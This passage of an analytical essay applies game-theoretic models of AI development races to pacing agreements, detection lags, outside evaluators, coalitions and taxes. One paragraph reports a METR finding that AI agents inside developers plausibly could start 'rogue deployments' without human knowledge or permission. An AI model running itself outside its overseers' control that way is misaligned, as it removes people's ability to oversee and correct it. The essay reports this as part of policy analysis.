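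A real hazard would probably rise as the leader got further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the changing one, and apply the cutoffs to that number. In one of their examples, the hazard starts at zero and climbs to about 3.2 after one time unit of racing, yet the effective hazard is only 0.9 because the firms care less about what happens later. If they discounted twice as fast, it would drop to about 0.53, barely enough for pacing (own calculation). Patience matters here only because the hazard grows with time; when the hazard is constant, the cutoffs are the same for patient and impatient firms.

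The lower cutoff is high. At a hazard of 0.4, disaster has a 33 percent chance of occurring in every time unit, and both firms still prefer racing. They would choose to race even if they decided together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar feature. Two players who always develop unsafely expect 68 points each if there is no risk, and two who always develop safely expect 59. The safe pair expects more than the unsafe pair only when the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent (own calculation). In that game, however, each player's risk falls only on that player.

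This argument counts only the profits that a disaster would destroy. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

A growing prize helps sustain an agreement in a repeated contest, but in this model profits grow because firms advance. The faster profits grow, the more the industry gives up by slowing down, and the greater the danger must be to justify restraint.

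Faster progress in safety has the opposite effect. Firms that keep to the threshold give up less by holding back, because they can move almost as fast as firms that race. If safety advances at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so only pacing is stable at a hazard of 0.3, whereas at the slower speed only racing is (own calculation). But Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing remains stable even when safety moves at nearly full speed, if the danger rises slowly enough as the leader pulls ahead.

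An agreement can also come too late. In this model, systems already past the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms far ahead of safety would face a long and risky wait. At a constant hazard of 0.8, two level firms would prefer pausing to racing only if safety could catch up within about 0.1 time units (own calculation).

### Why slowing down alone may gain nothing

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the follower keeps racing, the follower draws level after 0.2 time units. If the follower then keeps racing and the leader joins it, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per dollar of its initial profit. The leader would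 have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start, because the lead it gave up was worth more than the brief period of safety it gained.

If the follower also slows down once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader. The possible gain is about five times the possible loss, so the leader should try slowing down if it thinks there is at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will do the same (own calculations).

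That is an argument for a trial pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan of this kind, in which one frontier lab stops its capabilities work and resumes training if the others do not follow. In the model, the leader sees at once whether the follower has slowed down. But Irving points out that a company making a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies do not usually do.

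A trial also needs a leader. A firm that slows down while a level rival races loses profit and is no safer.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh think their own results might also apply to the two countries, but between the cutoffs in their model, mutual racing is rational too. Which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

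Firms that remember past behaviour can use a trigger strategy, with racing as the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this sustains permanent pacing if and only if, at every point, pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. The result covers a much wider range of profit formulas than the exponential one, but it requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Above that level the threat to race might not be credible, because a firm could do better by slowing down than by carrying it out.

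This result is stronger than the one for repeated contests, where firms can all prefer an agreement and still be too impatient to keep it. In this model rivals respond instantly, so a firm that cheats never builds a lead. Cheating only replaces a future of pacing with one of racing, so a firm has no reason to cheat if pacing is worth more.

Cooperation that benefits the firms may not be safe, however. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough (r + λ < α) and the hazard lies between the cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but taking turns carries a risk of disaster. An agreement that maximises the developers' profits could therefore be more dangerous than the pacing they would choose if they ignored the past.

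### How long a breach can stay hidden

AI companies often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a detection lag, L. A new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a time L has passed since the firm developed it.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one starts to race. For a time L, its rival sees nothing and keeps pacing. The rival then races as well, but by that time the cheat has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for good. With a constant hazard, the cheat's payoff is

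B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL))/k + e^(−kL)/m

where k = r − α + βg + λ and m = r − α + β + λ. These are the rates at which the cheat effectively discounts its profits while the rival paces (k) and while the rival races (m). The first term is what the cheat earns before the rival reacts, and the second is what it earns afterwards. Since k is smaller than m, a longer lag makes cheating more attractive.

Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than the value of pacing, 1/p, where p = r − g(α − β). Setting the two equal gives the longest tolerable lag:

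L* = (1/k) · ln[ pβ(1 − g) / (m((1 − g)α − λ)) ]

With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, the value of pacing is 0.4, k is 1.5 + λ and m is 2 + λ.

| Constant hazard | Value of mutual racing | Longest tolerable lag, in time units | The same lag if a time unit is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 4 months |
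| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 7 months |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit | No limit |

*Own calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.*

At a hazard of 0.8, a firm that cheats undetected for the full 0.35 time units gains a lead of about 0.17. This raises its profit by 19 percent for as long as both firms survive, which is just enough to compensate for the danger. When the hazard reaches 1, a firm would not run ahead of safety even if its rival never found out.

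A time unit has no fixed length, so the last column is only one way to read the results. In this example, profits grow by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit when both firms race. If AI profits would grow that fast in a year, a time unit is a year. A discount rate of 3 then makes the firms extremely impatient, because they value a dollar of profit a year away at five cents today. More patient firms can tolerate longer lags. At a hazard of 0.8, halving the discount rate raises the limit from 0.35 to 0.82, and doubling it cuts the limit to 0.16 (own calculation).

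If there is any lag, even a very short one, two level firms that expect each other to race will both race, however great the hazard, because neither can lower the danger alone. So even where the earlier table lists "Pacing only", a great enough danger does not guarantee restraint unless the firms also expect it of each other.

### What outside evaluators could change

The relevant lag ends when rivals learn about a new model, which could happen before its release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to let an outside evaluator work on site and report on their unreleased models. In the table, cutting the lag from four months to one would lower the hazard needed to keep firms pacing from 0.8 to 0.6.

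Testing shortly before a release does much less. According to miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the longest documented access period among recent models was apparently for OpenAI's GPT-5, which the evaluation group METR received four weeks before release. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, four weeks' notice still leaves about five months in which its rivals know nothing.

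For METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. The study was about whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. It was not designed to check compliance with a pacing agreement and would work poorly for that purpose.

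The assessment covered one month, ending on March 16, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. A firm that started racing on March 17 could have gone undetected for about eight months, which is longer than the table's limit at a hazard of 0.9. Companies could also leave the exercise without anyone announcing it, but firms in a pacing agreement need to know when another firm leaves. METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies' capabilities, though rivals would want that information. An evaluator that polices a pacing agreement would need continuous access, a duty to announce when a company withdraws that access, and a way to tell rivals how fast a firm is moving without revealing its methods.

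METR's findings also cast doubt on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a secret model is harmless until its release. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that cheats takes on the risk before it earns anything. Cheating is then less attractive to a firm that understands the danger, so an agreement may tolerate longer lags than the table shows. But cheating also exposes everyone else to the danger during the lag, without their knowledge.

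### When nobody wants to stop first

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's other model, the lag hides good behaviour, because a firm does not immediately see that its rival has stopped. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it cannot start again. Only pushing the frontier forward is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both have stopped. The firm that stops first keeps earning from what it has built, but its profits shrink for as long as its rival continues.

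If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the frontier at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started, and no further than a firm would take it if it believed its rival would stay at its current level. A firm with that belief is as optimistic as possible about its competitive position, so a danger great enough to stop it would stop any firm.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms share a prize according to the gap in their capabilities, under the logit rule. If the shares don't depend on capability, the firms stop when their technology reaches a level of 1.0. If the shares respond to the gap with a sensitivity of 1, the firms stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, and the hazard at 3.5 is more than two and a half times as high as at 1.0 (own calculation from their formulas). So a fiercer contest leads both firms to accept more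 danger, even when they can see everything.

Delay makes this worse. A firm that stops first has to wait for its rival to notice, and until then it loses profit and remains in danger. If news travels slowly enough, stopping first never pays and both firms may race until disaster strikes. In an example with a constant hazard, the slowest average rate of detection at which stopping first can pay is

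rα/(λ − α + β)

With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, this is 1/15, or an average lag of 15 time units. The disaster arrives after one time unit on average, so at this rate of detection it would come before the news about 94 percent of the time (own calculation). A firm would still be willing to stop first, because a safe future is worth 8.5 times as much to it as racing.

When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of the example. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the frontier overshoots its limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection lag.

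Suppose each firm also suspects that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, though its leaders might just not believe in the danger. If firms think their rivals are very unlikely to be rational, they will not stop, and disaster is certain. If they are somewhat more confident that their rivals are rational, two rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. If they are more confident still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two rational firms rarely race to the end.

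Faster detection can do harm in the middle of that range. It helps a firm that stops first, because its rival will notice and follow sooner. But if both firms plan to stop on an agreed date, faster detection also means that either one loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If both wait for that proof, neither stops on the agreed date.

In a version of the same example, each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is rational. If detection takes 2 time units on average, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between about 0.8 and 1.5, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. A firm finds it worth stopping first only if detection takes less than about 0.8 (own calculation). The 10 percent is low because racing is so ruinous in this example, so the exact figures should not be applied to real companies. But the pattern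 suggests that making an evaluator somewhat faster could weaken an agreement between developers that distrust each other, while making it much faster could rescue it.

Fast reporting therefore helps most when one company goes first and the others follow. In a pacing agreement, an evaluator would need to expose any firm that secretly speeds up and quickly confirm when a firm has slowed down.

### More firms, unknown risks and safety that depends on the race

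The upper limit on the frontier in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if they can all see each other stop. The last firm still active would want to stop at the limit, so the one before it can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. Each step of this argument requires that firms see instantly when another stops.

The pacing model's cutoffs cover only two firms, but they can extend to more if each extra rival lowers a firm's profits further. Suppose α is 2, g is 0.5 and every rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at a rate of 0.5. Pacing then beats racing when the hazard exceeds 0.75 with two firms and 0.25 with four, because each firm gains less from racing together when there are more of them. The hazard at which a leader would slow down alone stays at 1 (own calculation). More rivals therefore widen the range of hazards in which every firm would prefer that all of them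 pace, but none would slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They find that beyond a critical market size, firms race to artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms know the hazard and agree on it. Real developers disagree, and an agreement has to satisfy the least worried of them. In the main example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 will race, even if its rival puts it at 0.8 and is willing to pace. Evidence about the danger may therefore do more to support an agreement than any penalty, if the sceptical firm believes it.

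Uncertainty can also slow firms down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study firms that decide when to deploy a risky technology and can learn from what happens to their rivals. The advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But firms may instead wait to see what happens when a competitor deploys, so that too few of them enter the market. Firms can wait like this without an agreement, but at least one must deploy before the others can learn from it.

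The assumption that safety advances at its own speed may matter most. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, pacing would slow their work too. If pacing reduced g from 0.5 to 0.3 in the main example, the hazard at which pacing beats racing would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. If firms moved their researchers from capabilities to safety and raised g to 0.7, that threshold would fall to 0.3 (own calculation). An agreement that specifies how firms will use the time they gain may therefore be easier to keep than one that only requires them to slow down.

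## The case that agreements break: a decisive prize, unequal rivals and outsiders

The threat of retaliation works only if rivals can still carry it out. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If that is even roughly right, the loser will not be able to retaliate.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) start from the possibility of a decisive prize in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They argue that when the reward is that large, treating a race as bargaining over how to divide it makes little sense. Sceptics can add that firms outside an agreement profit from it, and that a leader and a laggard seldom want the same terms.

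### When one victory ends the contest

Suppose each round carries a probability h that somebody gains an advantage no rival can reverse, which ends the contest. This lowers a firm's discount factor from δ to δ(1 − h), just as any other doubt about whether there will be a next round would lower it.

If δ is 0.9 and h is 0.3, the weight is 0.63, just below the two thirds that two firms in a Tullock contest need to sustain a no-spending agreement. Two firms could sustain it if h were 0.26 or less, and five firms only if h were about 0.07 or less (own calculation).

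People disagree about how likely such a victory is. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". The research organisation RAND offers a framework for judging when a temporary lead in AI becomes a durable one, and warns that governments could overreact to leads that won't last. A government that did so would be acting as if h were high, which is enough to break an agreement.

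However, h, the chance that the race ends in a given round, depends on what the firms do. If they slow down, a decisive breakthrough becomes less likely in any given year. Suppose h is 30 percent when anyone competes fully but only 10 percent when both firms hold back. With δ at 0.9 and a prize of 100 per round, keeping the agreement is worth 50/(1 − 0.81), or about 263, to each firm, while cheating is worth 100 now and about 43 later. Two firms would keep the agreement even if restraint lowered h only from 30 percent to just under 28 percent, but five firms would need it below 10 percent (own calculation).

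That calculation treats the end of the race as a pure loss, but the sceptics are thinking of a race that somebody wins. If the winner of the last round also gets a final prize, W, a firm that cheats has a 30 percent chance of taking W at once, while a firm that keeps the agreement waits longer for an even chance at it. With the same numbers, a firm does better by cheating if W is more than about 730, or seven rounds' worth of ordinary prizes (own calculation).

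Slowing down therefore doesn't make the agreement hold for developers who think the final prize is worth far more than everything before it. It can even weaken the agreement by delaying the payoff they care about most. The example somewhat exaggerates the temptation to break the agreement, because it relies on Tullock's assumption that a token effort is certain to win against no effort.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

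A decisive prize can also give players a reason to race however bad a shared disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) studies a race in which the winner takes nearly everything but a catastrophe would hit everyone. Suppose the first player to deploy a technology gains 100 if all goes well, but there is a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every player loses D. The player that deploys first expects 60 − 0.4D, while a player that waits as its rival deploys expects −0.4D. Deploying first is better by 60, whatever the size of D (own calculation).

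In what the paper calls the "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar result for markets above a critical size. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

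This reasoning assumes that the rival will deploy regardless of what the player does. If waiting halves the chance that the rival deploys, the expected payoff from waiting is −0.2D, and waiting is better once D exceeds 300 (own calculation). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and adds that the gains from winning may be smaller than the racers believe.

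Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also fairly hopeful about one firm going first. In their model, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. This depends heavily on the commitment being convincing, because rivals have little reason to respond to one that the company can quietly reverse next quarter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slowed down alone could lose by it, because its rival might keep racing.

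Liability can restore deterrence in the winner-take-all model. A cost that falls only on the firm that deploys doesn't cancel out, because a firm can avoid it by waiting. Liability deters only if someone is left to collect after the disaster, or if the firm has to pay or insure itself beforehand.

### What a firm gains by leaving openly

A firm that wants to leave an agreement can announce this, rather than cheat in secret, and let the others keep holding back.

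Suppose n identical firms in a Tullock contest have agreed to spend next to nothing, so each earns V/n per round. One firm then leaves, and the others stay together as a coalition that chooses its spending jointly and competes as a single contestant. The contest now has two players, the firm that left and the coalition. Each player earns V/4, but the coalition has to divide its V/4 among n − 1 firms.

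| Firms at the start | Each earns in the full agreement | A firm that leaves earns, if the rest stay together | A firm that leaves earns, if the rest disband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 1 |

*Own calculation for a prize worth 100 in every round.*

No firm gains by leaving an agreement of up to four firms, but with five or more, a firm gains by leaving if the rest stay together. Patience does not remove the incentive to leave, because the gain is permanent. A firm that leaves a five-firm agreement earns 25 instead of 20 in every later round.

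If the coalition disbands as soon as anyone leaves, however, no firm gains by openly leaving a full agreement, whatever its size. All n firms would then compete separately, and the one that left would earn V/n², which is less than the V/n it would earn by staying.

But disbanding lowers the remaining firms' own earnings. In the five-firm case, the four that remain earn 6.25 each if they stay together and only 4 each if they disband, so they would rather accept one outsider than punish it. A fifth firm that foresees this can leave safely.

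The likely outcome is that four firms hold back and one doesn't, though all five would prefer to be the one that doesn't. If a second firm left and the other three stayed together, it would earn 11 instead of 6.25. But those three would then earn only 3.7 each, less than the 4 they could earn separately, so they would disband and all five firms would earn 4. A member of the four that foresees this stays and keeps its 6.25 (own calculations).

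Members of smaller pacts among the five firms earn less than they did under full competition. If three form a coalition, for example, the two outsiders each raise their spending from 16 to 22. An agreement benefits its members only if at least four of the five join. Among ten firms, at least eight must join (own calculation).

### How much depends on the coalition's form

Those results assume that a coalition competes as one contestant. In *Merger in Contests* (2000), Huck, Konrad and Müller find that a merger can be profitable, depending on what the contest looks like afterwards, how strongly spending affects the odds, and the number of contestants. Their *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (2002) adds that cooperating firms have to decide whether to keep all their products in the competition, a choice that depends on the shape of the contest success function.

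Tullock's rule, with spending raised to a power, shows why. At a power of 1, only the coalition's total spending matters, so one lab has the same chance of winning as four labs with the same combined budget. At a power of one half, spreading the money helps, because one entry of 100 counts as 10, while two entries of 50 together count as about 14. Above 1, the coalition does best by putting all its money into one entry.

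This affects what a firm gains by leaving the five-firm agreement, where it earned 20:

- At a power of one half, it earns about 22 if the four keep all their labs in the race.
- At a power of 1, it earns 25, as before.
- At a power of 1.5, it earns 12.5, and at 2 it earns nothing, because the two sides waste most or all of the prize fighting each other.

A firm no longer gains by leaving once the power exceeds 1.2 (own calculations). A fierce contest therefore protects a full agreement against open exits as well as secret cheating, provided the remaining four firms pool their effort. That condition is hard to meet, because the four have to spend about as much together as the outsider spends alone, and each would like the other three to do the spending.

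A pact can avoid early free riders by taking effect only when everyone has signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes this for a promise by AI firms to donate much of any extremely large profits. No firm can then stay out while the others bear the cost, so each should sign if it prefers everyone joining to no one joining. However, any single firm can block the deal.

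An agreement also can't bind firms that don't exist yet, and restraint makes a market more attractive to them. When five firms spend 16 each, a sixth can earn at most about 1.1 by entering. If the five halve their spending to 8, it can earn up to 13.5. With an entry cost of 4, the sixth firm would therefore enter only if the others held back (own calculation). An agreement among a few AI companies is less vulnerable to new entrants if reaching the frontier costs billions and takes years. If newcomers can catch up cheaply by copying, they may benefit from the members' restraint at the members' expense.

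### When rivals know each other's strength

Even without newcomers, firms may disagree about terms because some are stronger than others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that in a one-off race it can be dangerous for firms to tell each other how strong they are, though this seems a natural first step.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

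Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must take precautions that are lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking gives the second team about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The two are equal when

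s = Δ/e

The leader can be no safer than this without risking its lead, and the maximum safety level is 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the teams are level, it is 100 percent.

Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall risk:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60.0% |
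| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

*Own calculation from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 2 and e = 1.*

The danger here rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about their own strength and their rivals' positions. A team that doesn't know its own strength has little idea whether cutting corners would change the result. If a team knows it is weak, it has a reason to cut them, and a team that knows its rival is right behind it has a stronger reason.

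Armstrong and colleagues also note exceptions. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities. With μ and e both at 0.5, two teams face a risk of 67 percent if capabilities are public and 78 percent if they are private (own calculations). Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case.

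### How luck changes the effect of information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and use the logit rule so that luck also affects who wins. Their decisiveness parameter, m, measures how strongly a small lead affects the odds of winning.

In the model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is high. In the main example, this happens above m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning (own calculation). Below that level, close rivals have less reason to cut corners because doing so raises their chance of winning only slightly. The benefit of public information then matters more, since states that learn they are far apart compete less.

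The historical cases used to illustrate the model suggest that information about a rival's progress can either prevent a race or speed one up. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented that race. Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the Soviet Union had gone ahead, and the Eisenhower administration sped up a satellite programme it had not been treating as urgent. These cases make the mechanisms plausible but don't test the model, partly because nobody can measure decisiveness directly.

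Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous in this model. It can still make a full agreement easier to keep in repeated contests, because a worse race is a stronger threat against breaking the agreement.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. An agreement that covers only the leading developers has the same weakness if trailing developers can also do great damage.

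### Why openness can still support an agreement

Armstrong and colleagues find openness dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. A team can use what it knows about a rival to decide how much to gamble, but it can't reward the rival for being careful or punish it for cutting corners.

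Repetition changes this. Take two equally capable teams with an enmity of 1, who know they are level. In a single race both drop all precautions, disaster is certain, and both get nothing. Now suppose they race again with every new generation of AI, as long as no disaster has happened. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and expects 0.5 per race. A team that shaves its precautions very slightly wins for certain and expects almost 1. If its rival then abandons the agreement, both get nothing from the next race on. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

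0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means a discount factor of at least 0.5 (own calculation). Being level made the single race as dangerous as possible, but in the repeated one it makes the punishment as harsh as possible. As with other harsh punishments, one may doubt that either team would go through with it.

The calculation works only if each team can see what precautions the other takes. This is different from knowing the other's strength, which is what Armstrong and colleagues warn about. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require. An inspector could in principle confirm that each firm is keeping to the agreed pace and precautions without publishing who is ahead. This would be difficult in AI, because the test results that reveal a breach also show which firm is ahead.

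### What a laggard would accept

Unequal teams have a harder problem, which openness alone can't solve. If one team is known to be stronger and both promise full precautions, the stronger team always wins Armstrong's race. With an enmity of 1, the weaker team gets nothing with or without the agreement. It has no reason to sign, and if it does sign, it has a good reason to cheat.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when such a laggard becomes dangerous. In its model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

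The laggard waits when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning, and the danger then rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and even its weaker technology might win, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up. This differs from Armstrong's model, where close races are the most dangerous, because here states that are level in knowledge can wait for a safer chance to win.

In their model, faster safety research can also weaken restraint. In one example with low enmity, if a state's most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Above about 20 percent, they can hold back until they are level and then use the safer version. Lowering the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the overall risk of the race. Once the states are always deploying the most powerful version, further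 safety improvements make the race safer.

One remedy is to give the laggard something other than a chance to win. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects its use. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

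Sharing the prize can also help. Bova and colleagues show that a pledge to donate winnings works in Armstrong's model like reducing enmity, because a losing firm cares less about who wins. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and the other firms consider those donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster instead of just as bad. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.30 to 0.48 (own calculation). Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

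They are less confident about what happens after somebody wins. They note that a firm making an enormous profit from advanced AI may also gain the power to disrupt the legal proceedings that would force it to pay. A promise to share the prize is therefore weakest when the prize is decisive, so firms would need to transfer shares or money before anyone knows who will win.

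## The case for taxes, subsidies and public procurement

A government can change what developers gain from racing, holding back or breaking an agreement by taxing the winner, paying for partial results or buying the research itself. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri argue for all three, using an all-pay model of a race for general AI that they circulated in 2018 and published in 2020. They conclude that taxing AI and using public procurement (government purchases of research or of products that don't yet exist) would reduce the danger and encourage the racers to cooperate.

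Their equations show that a tax reduces investment. But the model does not include cooperation, and lower investment does not necessarily help rivals keep an agreement.

### Why only the strongest team invests

In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a team that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability

a · x/(b + x + y)

The number a is the best chance the team's technology can give it, however much the team spends. The number b measures how hard the research is even without a rival. Unlike a Tullock contest, this one can end with no winner.

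The prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c. A team wants the highest chance of winning that it can get without expecting to lose money, so it invests until its expected winnings equal its costs:

a · x/(b + x + y) = c · x, which gives x + y = a/c − b

Naudé and Dimitri call a/c − b the competition coefficient. It is the combined investment by both teams at which a team just breaks even.

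A team with a = 0.6, c = 0.5 and b = 0.2 has a coefficient of 1.0. A rival that differs only in its best chance, a = 0.5, has a coefficient of 0.8. Once total investment reaches 0.8, the rival would expect a loss on any further investment, but the stronger team keeps investing. In equilibrium, the stronger team invests 1.0, the rival invests nothing, and general AI arrives with a probability of 50 percent (own calculation). The same logic holds for any number of teams. If several tie for the highest coefficient, they can divide the total investment in any way.

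Naudé and Dimitri infer that few teams will compete seriously, which would make the race easier to control. This inference depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it would invest only 0.29 when it has no rival, which leaves room for the other team to enter. In equilibrium, the weaker team then invests 0.63 and the stronger one 0.17 (own calculation from their formulas). A company whose shareholders want a return could therefore lose the lead to a weaker one that only wants to win.

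### What a tax and a second prize do to the race

A tax that takes a share t of the winner's prize lowers the coefficient to (1 − t)a/c − b. In the example, a 30 percent tax cuts the stronger team's investment from 1.0 to 0.64, and a tax of about 83 percent reduces it to zero. The chance that anyone builds general AI falls much less at first. The 30 percent tax lowers it from 50 to 46 percent, because the first units of investment raise that chance the most (own calculation).

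Naudé and Dimitri want the tax rate to fall as the AI becomes friendlier. The government would score the winning system from 0 (least friendly) to 1 (friendliest). If the tax rate is 1 minus the score, a system that scores 0.7 is taxed at 30 percent.

The teams in the model cannot choose how friendly their AI will be. If they could, a team expecting a score of 0.7 could accept a 29 percent increase in its unit costs to raise the score to 0.9 and still make the same investment. The tax can also change which team invests. If the stronger team's AI would score 0.7 and the weaker team's 0.9, their coefficients become 0.64 and 0.70, so the weaker but friendlier team invests instead (own calculations). This is a good argument for such a tax if the teams can predict their scores.

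A second prize has the opposite effect on investment. Suppose the government pays a quarter of the main prize for an advanced but not dominant system, and the stronger team has at most a 40 percent chance of getting one. The team's investment rises from 1.0 to 1.2, and the chance of general AI rises slightly, to 51 percent (own calculation). Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that a second prize makes general AI more likely and public control more urgent, but they still recommend it. One of their reasons is that a higher standard of investment might keep weaker teams out, although in their basic model those teams already invest nothing.

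In their algebra, a tax is a negative second prize, so using both pushes investment up and down at the same time. A tax of about a sixth would cancel the second prize in the example (own calculation). The combination makes more sense if the second prize rewards safe systems and the tax falls on dangerous ones.

The model doesn't include agreements or, as Bova and colleagues note, safety. Its teams would have a reason to reject a slowdown, because they care only about winning and not about saving money. If two equal teams with the example's numbers invest 0.5 each, each has a 25 percent chance of winning. If both halve their investment, each team's chance falls to 21 percent (own calculation).

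Naudé and Dimitri make a case for procurement that is separate from their equations. They argue that a public buyer could require safety constraints in the design, pay for complementary technologies and coordinate research that firms would otherwise duplicate. They also regard general AI as a public good that needs only one successful effort, so a coalition of governments could lead that effort for everyone. They accept that this would amount to nationalising it. A government-led effort would end a race between companies inside the coalition but not one between rival coalitions.

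### What makes an agreement easier to keep

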